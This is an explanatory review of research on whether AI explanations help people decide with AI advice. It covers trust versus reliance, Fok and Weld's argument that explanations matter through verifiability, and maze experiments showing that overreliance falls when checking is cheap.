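# Do explanations help people who decide with AI advice? Checking costs, restated confidence and NIST's treatment of explainability

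## What is an explanation supposed to do for someone deciding with AI advice?

Explainable AI is research on making the output of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns AI-advised decisions, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a bank employee might decide on a loan, or a doctor on a biopsy, with a model's prediction in view. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) divides such a decision into two steps. The AI first makes a recommendation on one case, possibly with an explanation. The person then decides, using the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation. Here, "explanation" means anything that accompanies a recommendation to give reasons or support for it.

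Suppose a loan officer opens an application and the screen reads "likely to default". The software could add any of the following:

- a confidence score, i.e. the model's stated probability that its answer is right, such as 81%
- a feature-importance explanation, which displays the inputs that most influenced the output. For a loan this is often a bar chart, with perhaps a long bar for a missing credit history and a short one for income
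- similar past cases, e.g. three earlier applicants with much the same income and loan amount
- a written rationale, meaning reasons in ordinary sentences, usually from a language model
- a source passage, meaning text from a document that the officer can compare with the AI's answer. In a loan file it might be the page of a bank statement with two returned payments.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built several of these screens for an online experiment with 288 people. They used a public set of 614 loan requests and a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. One group saw only the applicant's details. A second also saw the prediction, its confidence score and the model's overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of that plus one type of explanation each. Two of the four types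 are not in the list above: "if-then" rules that reproduce the model's answer, and counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have changed that answer. The similar-cases screen showed the three nearest earlier applications with the model's own prediction for each. These predictions are more output from the same model, though a loan officer could mistake them for evidence about real borrowers.

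Developers also use explanations to debug models, auditors use them to check compliance with law or policy, and rejected applicants may need them to appeal. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may do little to help an officer deciding a single application.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, measured by whether they follow it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily researchers confuse the two. They compare two 2019 experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people accepted a model's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and reported that explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale to ask people about a university admissions algorithm,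 and reported no effect. These results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

People's trust in an AI only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated moderately (r = .425) with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in that behaviour.

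Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Counting either is harder than it sounds, because agreement with the AI need not be reliance at all. An officer who had already decided to refuse the loan, and then reads "likely to default", agrees with the model without having relied on it. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision before the advice appears and let the participant revise it afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a design of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) applies it to loan applications. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write the same idea into their definition. For them the level of reliance is a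 conditional probability:

Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

Cases in which the two agree from the start drop out.

### Calibration, faithfulness and complementary performance

A confidence score is useful to the officer only to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 should be correct. Cau and Spano deliberately chose cases that broke this match. In each participant's main session of eight loan requests, the model was right on two of the four with high scores (68 to 85 out of 100) and three of the four with low scores (9 to 43). Participants still followed the high-confidence advice more often.

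An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the model's output. Bar charts of feature importance often come from methods such as SHAP, which estimate after the fact how much each input contributed, so they may misdescribe a complicated model. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The chart may accurately show that the missing credit history drove the prediction of default, and the applicant may still repay. A written rationale unrelated to the model's internal computation might still direct the officer to the document that settles the decision.

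The most demanding standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Many systems meet a lower standard, in which the person does better with the AI than without it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first "synergy" and the second "augmentation". The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, in which the combinations beat unaided people on average but did significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI. The lower standard is easy to meet when the model is good, because a weak decision-maker will improve by copying its answers without judging them.

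### A worked example

This example uses assumed numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A group of users decides 200 yes/no cases with advice from an AI that gets 160 right and 40 wrong. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision. The number of right decisions is therefore the number of right recommendations users accept plus the number of wrong ones they reject.

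| What users see | Right answers accepted (of 160) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Errors caught | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 140 | 28 | 12 | 152 (76%) |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 156 | 36 | 4 | 160 (80%) |
| Answer with an explanation they can check | 156 | 12 | 28 | 184 (92%) |
| No users: the AI decides | 160 | 40 | 0 | 160 (80%) |

The persuasive explanation adds eight right decisions, so a developer who compared only the final accuracy of the top two rows would conclude that it works. Users now reject only 4 right answers instead of 20, but they also catch only 4 errors instead of 12, and their accuracy is the same as the AI's alone. If the purpose of the human decision-maker is to stop the model's mistakes, the explanation has made that person less useful. With the explanation they can check, users still reject only 4 right answers,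 and they catch 28 of the 40 errors. Their 92% accuracy counts as complementary performance, provided that the same people would have scored lower unaided.

Whether a persuasive explanation improves decisions depends on the AI's accuracy. In the example, the explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 10 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20. Decisions improve overall if the AI is right 80% of the time. If it is right two-thirds of the time, the gain and loss cancel out, and below that the explanation makes decisions worse.

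Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured something close to the persuasive row. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose listings so that 75% of the advice was right. Half of the participants also read written rationales. People accepted 74.6% of the right recommendations with a rationale and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong ones with a rationale and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose a little with rationales, but even the best of the experiment's four groups reached only 66.9%, below GPT-5.1's own 75%. The study excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have caught more of the wrong recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its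 Parts?*, had already reported that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give a theoretical reason not to expect too much from explanations. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, they compare a real decision-maker with an ideal one, who knows how the case data relate to the outcomes and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove that this ideal reasoner, given the case data and the prediction, gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. The bar chart on the loan screen adds no information about the applicant to what is already in the file. If it helps, that is because the officer has limited time and attention and would otherwise have missed something. The proof does not obviously extend to every source passage, because a page from a document the officer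 did not have is new information that even an ideal reasoner could use.

### Two meanings of "appropriate reliance"

Researchers often state the goal as "appropriate reliance" rather than complementary performance. Fok and Weld argue that the phrase has come to cover two ideas, which they call outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a recommendation that turns out to be right or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the recommendation if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, and rejects it otherwise.

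Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome because nobody can assign the grade until the result is known, and the result depends partly on luck. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world made a sound choice even if the treatment failed. In a loan example, two applications are identical in every field, the AI marks both "unlikely to default", and the officer approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the officer relied appropriately on the first recommendation and overrelied on the second, although nothing on screen distinguished them. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain and defers to the AI, that is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

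Two people can also get full marks for reliance under outcome grading and still end up with very different results. In another of their examples, the task is to sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is 80% accurate alone, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%, but its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right. Each accepts the AI's right answers and solves the remaining 90% of cases alone. Avery ends up at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, yet both get the same grade for reliance.

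Guo, Wu and colleagues also argue for separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, and the 200 cases illustrate why. With the answer alone, users accepted 28 wrong answers and rejected 20 right ones, which suggests that their main fault was relying on the AI too much. But they scored 76% and the AI 80%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Users accepted 168 recommendations with the answer alone (140 right and 28 wrong) and also 168 with the explanation they could check (156 right and 12 wrong). Correct decisions rose from 152 to 184 entirely because users accepted different recommendations.

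Experiments still often count results by outcome, probably because this requires only the correct answers. These counts show how many errors get past the user, which a bank will want to know, but not how many of those errors a careful officer could have caught.

Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded meaning, but it doesn't specify what the person should base their expectation on. The AI's track record alone is a poor basis, because someone who always defers to the stronger party can never outperform it. The details of the case are a better basis. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. The recommendation itself can also be a cue if the model rarely errs in one direction. People may also misjudge their own accuracy, and then even a sound strategy produces poor decisions. An explanation is another cue,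 but Fok and Weld hold that it rarely adds to the others unless it lets the user verify whether the particular recommendation is right.

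## When does an explanation let a user check an answer quickly?

Fok and Weld made their case for verification in a 2023 paper, which they revised in 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person makes the final choice, so the AI's advice matters only through what the person accepts or rejects.
2. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to overrule it on some cases where it is wrong, without losing as much by overruling it where it is right.
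3. This requires a way to tell wrong answers from right ones. Solving every case from scratch is one way, but it saves no time and the person makes their usual mistakes.
4. An explanation therefore helps only to the extent that it lowers the verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to check one recommendation.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom shows whether the answer is right. Most tasks also don't allow an easy check, whatever the explanation.

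Fok and Weld use earlier experiments to support their claims about typical explanations and typical tasks. Evidence could overturn those claims, but it is unlikely to overturn the rest of the argument, which is close to arithmetic.

The effort needed to check an answer also depends on how the screen presents the information and on who is checking. A loan officer can check a bank statement faster if someone has marked the two returned payments, and some people are more willing than others to make the effort.

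### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze, which researchers also use in experiments on overreliance. The AI's answer is that a path leads from the start to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of that path. Solving a large maze means trying many branches and backing out of dead ends, but a user can check the drawing by following one line to see whether it crosses a wall.

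They compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method.

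One NP-complete problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total. For example, the list might be 14, 23, 31, 42, 58, 67, 75, 89 and the total 170. Eight numbers allow 255 selections, and thirty would allow more than a billion. But if someone offers the certificate "14, 67 and 89", two additions confirm that the answer is yes.

For a person with a pencil, a maze is like an NP-complete problem in that a solution is harder to find than to check. Solving a maze is not NP-complete, though, since software can solve even a large one quickly.

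This check can confirm a correct answer, but a failed check does not show that no correct answer exists. If the AI instead offers 23, 58 and 75, which add up to 156, the user learns only that this selection fails. Similarly, a drawn path that runs through a wall is a bad explanation, but the maze may have another way out. An AI that answers "there is no path" needs evidence other than a drawn path, such as an unbroken wall between the start and the exit.

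An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let the user check the whole answer. Fok and Weld argue that a drawing of 90% of the path might save enough effort to produce complementary performance.

A small change to the question can make the same drawing nearly useless. In another of Fok and Weld's variants, the maze has three exits and the user must decide which is closest to the start by path length. The AI recommends an exit and draws a path to it. The user can confirm that the path is legal and count its steps, say 40, but can't tell from it whether another exit is only 35 steps away. Fok and Weld offer two untested hypotheses, that the single path will not produce complementary performance and that drawings of the shortest paths to all three exits will. Even with three drawings, the user has to trust the AI that each path is the shortest to its exit, because a legal 52-step path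 to the second exit does not prove that no shorter one exists.

### One format, two tasks

Fok and Weld also show that the usefulness of an explanation does not depend on its format alone. In one example, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights text in an encyclopedia-style passage that gives his place and date of birth. A reader who trusts the source needs to read only the highlighted text. In the other example, the AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights phrases in it. The reviewer first praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the praise will accept the wrong answer. Catching the error requires reading to the end, which means doing the whole task without help.

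The Einstein passage allows a one-step check, which is verification by a single inspection. Four conditions make this possible, and a loan decision with a feature-importance chart fails most of them:

| Condition | Einstein's birthplace, with a source passage | Film review, with highlighted phrases | Loan, with a feature-importance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can determine the answer now | Yes | Usually | No, default lies in the future |
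| The explanation contains what settles it | Yes | No, the rest of the review may reverse the verdict | No |
| The user can recognise a right answer | Yes | Yes, after reading the whole review | Only in part |
| The user can trust the source | Yes, if the reference work is reliable | Yes, the review is the thing to be judged | Partly, since the file may contain errors |

Checking the maze answer takes less trust than checking the Einstein answer because the maze itself is on the page. A user who checks an answer against a source passage has to trust whoever wrote the document and trust that the software copied it correctly.

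Psychologists who study groups of people had worked on a similar problem decades earlier. Patrick Laughlin and his co-authors used the word "demonstrability" for the degree to which a group member who has found a solution can show the others that it is right. As Fok and Weld summarise the idea, a solution is demonstrable under these conditions:

- the group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as the rules of algebra
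- the group has enough information to reach a solution within that system
- members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution
- the member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin and Ellis reported in 1986 that when a solution was demonstrable, a group needed only one member to find it. In an AI-advised decision, the AI takes that member's place. Laughlin called tasks with demonstrable answers, such as Sudoku, "intellective". "Judgmental" tasks, such as matters of taste, are at the other end of his scale, and a group succeeds at them by reaching agreement. Fok and Weld count loan applications and predictions of reoffending as judgmental. These fit the category only loosely, because a borrower, for example, eventually repays or defaults, but on the day of the decision nobody can demonstrate which will happen.

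A doubtful member of a human group can also ask questions, which most explanation screens don't allow. Fok and Weld suggest interactive explanations for this reason, but note that these take more time and effort to use.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measure verifiability directly by scoring how well a language model's written rationales help a reader judge its answers. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the rationale. The score is the share of correct judgements once the reader has the rationale, averaged over the four groups. Accepting every answer gives a score of 0.5, however accurate the model is.

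Most of this work used other language models in place of human readers, because human judgements are slow to collect. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lowest, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. Changing a rationale's style or how confident it sounded did not help. Scores rose when the researchers added information from outside the original answer, either by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem or by running an external fact-check. This supports the condition that an explanation must contain the information that settles the question. In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% when they also had the rationale, so they could evidently do most of the checking without it.

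### Good reasons for wrong answers, bad reasons for right ones

An explanation that cannot confirm an answer might still reveal a mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes this way, particularly when the flaw is obvious, but they give two reasons why they often don't.

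They call one "plausible but wrong". The AI makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, as in the film review, so the explanation gives the user no cause for suspicion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, and cites other researchers who use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

In the other case, the AI is "right for the wrong reason". The doctor sees the mark outside the lung and rejects the diagnosis, but the patient does have cancer. A bad explanation does not show that the diagnosis is wrong, just as a bad path through the maze does not show that the answer is "no". A careful doctor avoids this error by treating the bad explanation as no evidence either way, but then has to read the scan from scratch, so the AI saves no time.

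Chance also limits what any explanation can do, as with the two identical loan applications where only one loan was repaid. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants with the same record reoffend. The best prediction for each of them is "will not reoffend", which is right for 70 of the 100. No explanation based on the record can identify the 30 who will reoffend. A judge can usefully check that the record is accurate and that the 30% figure comes from good data, but these checks cannot verify the prediction for one defendant.

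### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Some researchers would object that an explanation must be faithful to be useful. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reasons a language model gives for its output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect how the model produced it.

Fok and Weld reply that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer by fast, intuitive thinking and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer, but a listener may still be able to use it to check the answer. Similarly, a language model might produce "Ulm" from patterns in its training data, after which a search tool finds the encyclopedia sentence. The sentence played no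 part in producing the answer, but a user can confirm the answer by reading it. A list of all the weights in a large linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) is perfectly faithful, but no loan officer could use it to check a prediction.

This reply is convincing for one decision, but a loan officer may make hundreds with the same model. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test of faithfulness on this benefit. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. An officer who learned in this way that a missing credit history strongly affects the model's recommendations would know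 what it would probably recommend for a recent immigrant, but not whether that recommendation was right.

### Can intuition expose errors without a full check?

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make the same distinction mathematically, separating what the model will predict from what the right answer is. They consider explanations that software computes from the model alone. Such an explanation can help users guess a prediction they cannot see. They prove that once users can see the prediction, the explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the right answer, or of whether the model has made an error, unless they bring some intuition about the task, meaning any relevant knowledge or belief, right or wrong.

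They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but it can't judge whether the connection makes sense. A human reader can, using intuition about whether the input should matter at all (relevance) or whether it pushes the answer in the right direction (mechanism). On this view, explanations can help people catch errors even when they don't establish the correct answer.

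Intuition can also mislead. In the hotel review dataset that Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss, the word "Chicago" helped to distinguish fake reviews from real ones. All the fake reviews were of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to give fewer specific details, such as the neighbourhood. But the word seems irrelevant, so a sensible user might reject a verdict that depends on it.

Their experiment had 242 participants judge whether people earned more than $50,000, from age and education alone. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations. Some participants saw the inputs only as "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuition. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, against 54.3% for those who saw the real names. Seventy participants believed that age and education both raise income and that education matters more. They agreed with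 90.7% of a set of predictions when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% of the same predictions when it highlighted age. Intuition clearly affected how people used the explanations, but the experiment measured agreement with invented predictions, so it cannot show that intuition made anyone's decisions more accurate.

Fok and Weld agree that every check requires some knowledge of the task. Even in the maze, the user must know that a path may not cross a wall. They reply that, in practice, explanations meant to expose errors through intuition do not seem to produce complementary performance on most tasks.

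One of the exceptions they cite is *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a small experiment with 26 participants. Half predicted incomes from census profiles, and half guessed professions from online biographies. Each person decided 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases again with a random forest's predictions. Eight of the cases came with a feature-importance explanation, and each of the other eight came with two similar past cases, shown with the model's predictions and the true answers.

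| Task | Person alone | With feature importance | With similar cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

The similar cases were useful largely because they showed where the model had gone wrong before. Copying the true answer from the nearest case would have been right only 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions. But participants who saw that the model had misjudged both similar people became more willing to overrule it. The model had misjudged both in 23 of the 78 cases where its recommendation was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants decided correctly in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong.

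The true answers were probably essential. Chen, Liao and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Wang and Yin, who chose only examples the model had classified correctly. Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature importance did. Cau and Spano's screen of similar loan applications could not have revealed past mistakes either, because it showed only the model's predictions.

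The experiment is weaker evidence for complementary performance than the table suggests. Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory, and about three-quarters of the participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. The researchers also deliberately included extra model errors, so the models were right 62.5% of the time in the experiment, compared with 80.8% for incomes and 75.4% for professions on ordinary cases. If participants had handled right and wrong recommendations as well at those ordinary error rates as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 80.7% and 75.8% with the similar cases, no real improvement on the models alone.

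## Do people check more when checking is cheap?

An easy check improves decisions only if people do it. By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that people accepted at least as many wrong AI recommendations with explanations as without them. Some researchers blamed mental habits that are hard to change, such as avoiding effort or taking the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, often without noticing, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

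On this view, the earlier experiments gave people little reason to check. In one of them, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question unaided. People do check a machine's suggestions in other settings. For example, few would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss without checking it first.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited online workers in the US and gave them mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. Small mazes were 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and large ones 50 × 50. The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its recommendations in advance so that exactly 80% were right, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. When the AI recommended a wrong exit, its path to that exit ran through a wall, so an explanation that showed the whole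 path always contained evidence of the mistake.

Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. In the main session they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Those with small and medium mazes solved 30, and the AI was wrong on six of them. Those with large mazes solved 15, and the AI was wrong on three.

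| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI's path was highlighted | Highlighting reduced overreliance on large mazes only |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | More overreliance with written directions |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How visibly the drawing showed that the path crossed a wall | No overreliance with the most obvious drawing |
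| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation, to see how much pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more on harder mazes and for the highlighted path |

The second and third studies reused groups from earlier ones, so there were 731 participants in all.

In the first study, half the participants saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. On large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighting. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 2.4 and 15.8 (the 95% credible interval). *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of this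 study, reports coefficients which imply that a typical participant on a typical large maze would accept a wrong answer about 67% of the time with the answer alone and 27% with the highlighted path. These are model estimates, not observed percentages, but they suggest that many people still accepted an answer whose path visibly crossed a wall.

Highlighting had no clear effect on medium mazes, and none on small ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted the result for small mazes, because an easy maze takes little effort to solve with or without help. But the workshop coefficients imply that a typical participant accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers on small mazes even without highlighting. Highlighting could hardly lower that rate, so most other theories would have predicted the same result.

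In an exploratory analysis, highlighting also made people's final answers on large mazes more accurate. The comparison was with people who saw only the AI's answer, so it is not evidence of complementary performance.

In the second study, new participants saw the same path as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). On both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with the directions as with the highlighted path. People who read the directions did no better than those who had no explanation. The comparison between directions and highlighting is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the two explanations contain the same information and differ mainly in the work needed to use it.

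In the third study, the researchers tried to make the AI's mistakes on large mazes as obvious as possible. In one version the highlighting stopped where the path hit a wall, and in another it continued in blue beyond the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer. But each of them saw only three wrong recommendations, so the group made about 45 relevant decisions. If people actually accepted 5% of wrong answers and each decision were independent, a group this size would still have about a one in ten chance of accepting none. The blue path is also an unrealistic aid, because software that can detect that its path crosses a wall could withdraw the answer.

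The fourth study used large mazes and paid each participant a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus as with the 50-cent bonus. They were nearly 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it, so highlighting the path had more effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold.

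### Putting a price on an explanation

In the fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much an explanation was worth to the people using it. They adapted a method from psychology called cognitive effort discounting, in which people choose between a harder task at full pay and an easier one at lower pay. Researchers adjust the lower pay after each choice until the person finds the two offers about equally attractive. The difference in pay at that point shows how much money the person would give up to avoid the extra effort.

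Here participants chose between a harder task, a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and an easier one, a maze with the answer and an explanation, at first for 50 credits. If a participant chose the explanation, giving up 50 credits, the next offer for the easier task was lower. If they refused, the offer rose to halfway between the old one and 100, which was 75 credits. After five choices, the researchers subtracted the final offer from 100 to measure how much the participant valued the explanation. A final offer of 80 meant a value of 20 credits.

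People valued a highlighted path about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they valued it about 19 credits more than written directions. The averages in the workshop paper's appendix are about 25 credits for the highlighted path and 7 for the directions, or 2.5 cents and 0.7 cents a maze, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents.

The formula printed in the 2023 paper does not quite match this procedure. After someone accepts an offer, the formula sets the next one to the average of the last two. Someone who accepted 50 credits and then 25 would next see an offer of 37.5, although under the procedure the offer should fall again. The formula may be a misprint. If the software did use it, the credit values are only rough, but the same rule applied to both types of explanation.

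### Does the result extend beyond mazes?

Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried to test the theory with questions about Wikipedia articles. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in it. They preregistered two such studies, publishing the plans in advance, but stopped both early because they saw no large effect.

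Their explanation is that five paragraphs are not much harder than one, because people can skim for key words. In the second study, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the hard version without highlights wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Looking up a fact in a document is also much closer to ordinary work than solving a maze, and most of the checks on language-model answers described in a later section are lookups like this.

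The mazes also had unusually good explanations, since a line through a wall clearly showed that an answer was wrong. An ordinary feature-importance explanation may contain nothing as decisive. Vasconcelos told Stanford University's AI institute, for its article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

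### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their model in words. A simple formula shows how the costs and benefits interact. Suppose that:

- the AI is right with probability *a*
- a right decision is worth *b*, and a wrong one nothing
- checking costs *v*, and catches a wrong answer with probability *d*
- solving the case alone costs *s*, and succeeds with probability *h*.

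Someone who accepts every answer unchecked earns *a·b* on average. Someone who checks pays *v* every time, and benefits only when the AI is wrong and the check reveals it. They then solve the case alone, which is worth *h·b − s*. If the check never raises a false alarm about a right answer, checking is better than blind acceptance when:

(1 − a) · d · (h·b − s) > v

Take some assumed numbers: a = 0.8, b = 10, d = 0.9, h = 0.95 and s = 3. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.9 × (9.5 − 3) = 1.17, so checking pays if it costs less than 1.17. Suppose that these numbers describe a large maze, and that following a highlighted path costs 0.5 and following written directions costs 2. The average payoffs are then:

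| What the user does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Solves the maze alone | 6.50 |
| Accepts the AI's answer unchecked | 8.00 |
| Follows the highlighted path, then decides | 8.67 |
| Follows the written directions, then decides | 7.17 |

The highlighted path is worth following, but a user with only the written directions does better to ignore them and accept the answer. On a small maze, the effort of solving alone might be only 0.3. Solving alone would then be worth 9.2, already better than blind acceptance, so an explanation makes less difference. This is roughly the pattern in the first two studies. Raising the value of a right decision from 10 to 20 increases the limit from 1.17 to 2.88, which makes even the written directions worth following. People in the fourth study also overrelied less when a right answer paid more.

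People have less reason to check a more accurate AI, because more checks only confirm a right answer. If the AI is right 98% of the time instead of 80%, the limit in the formula falls from 1.17 to 0.02 × 0.9 × 6.5 = 0.117, and following the highlighted path is no longer worthwhile. To bring the limit back to 1.17, a right decision would have to be worth about 72 instead of 10.

Skipping the check may then be sensible for a user who bears all the consequences. But in many decisions made with AI advice, someone else bears most of them. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant may lose very little, while the applicant loses the loan. The officer can have good reason to skip a check that would be well worth making if the applicant's loss counted too.

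False alarms make checking even less attractive. Suppose a user wrongly rejects 10% of the AI's right answers and solves those cases alone. Each false alarm reduces the payoff from 10 to 6.5. With the 80% accurate AI, this lowers the limit from 1.17 to 0.89. With the 98% accurate AI, the user loses more from false alarms than they gain from catching errors, so checking would not be worthwhile even if it took no effort. At that accuracy, an effortless check is worthwhile only if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 3.4% of right answers.

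People don't literally make these calculations, and the maze participants had to guess the AI's accuracy from practice. But the studies show that behaviour changes with effort and reward in the direction the model predicts, and Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Part of the effect might have a simpler cause, though, because a path that turns blue at a wall catches the eye, and a user may notice the mistake without deciding to look for it.

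### Two kinds of difficulty

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. In its experiment, explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which predicted the profession from the words in the biography. About half the participants also saw a feature-importance explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the prediction. Everyone judged some biographies alone and then others with the AI, which was right on 14 of 19.

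Zhang and colleagues measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the profession when they had no AI. If everyone chose the same profession, the biography scored 0, even if they were all wrong. If the answers were spread evenly over the five professions, it scored 1. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong scored from 0.1, where about 92% of people gave the most common answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

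For the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw only its answer. The gap shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with mistakes slightly more often. The researchers had expected explanations to have no effect on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

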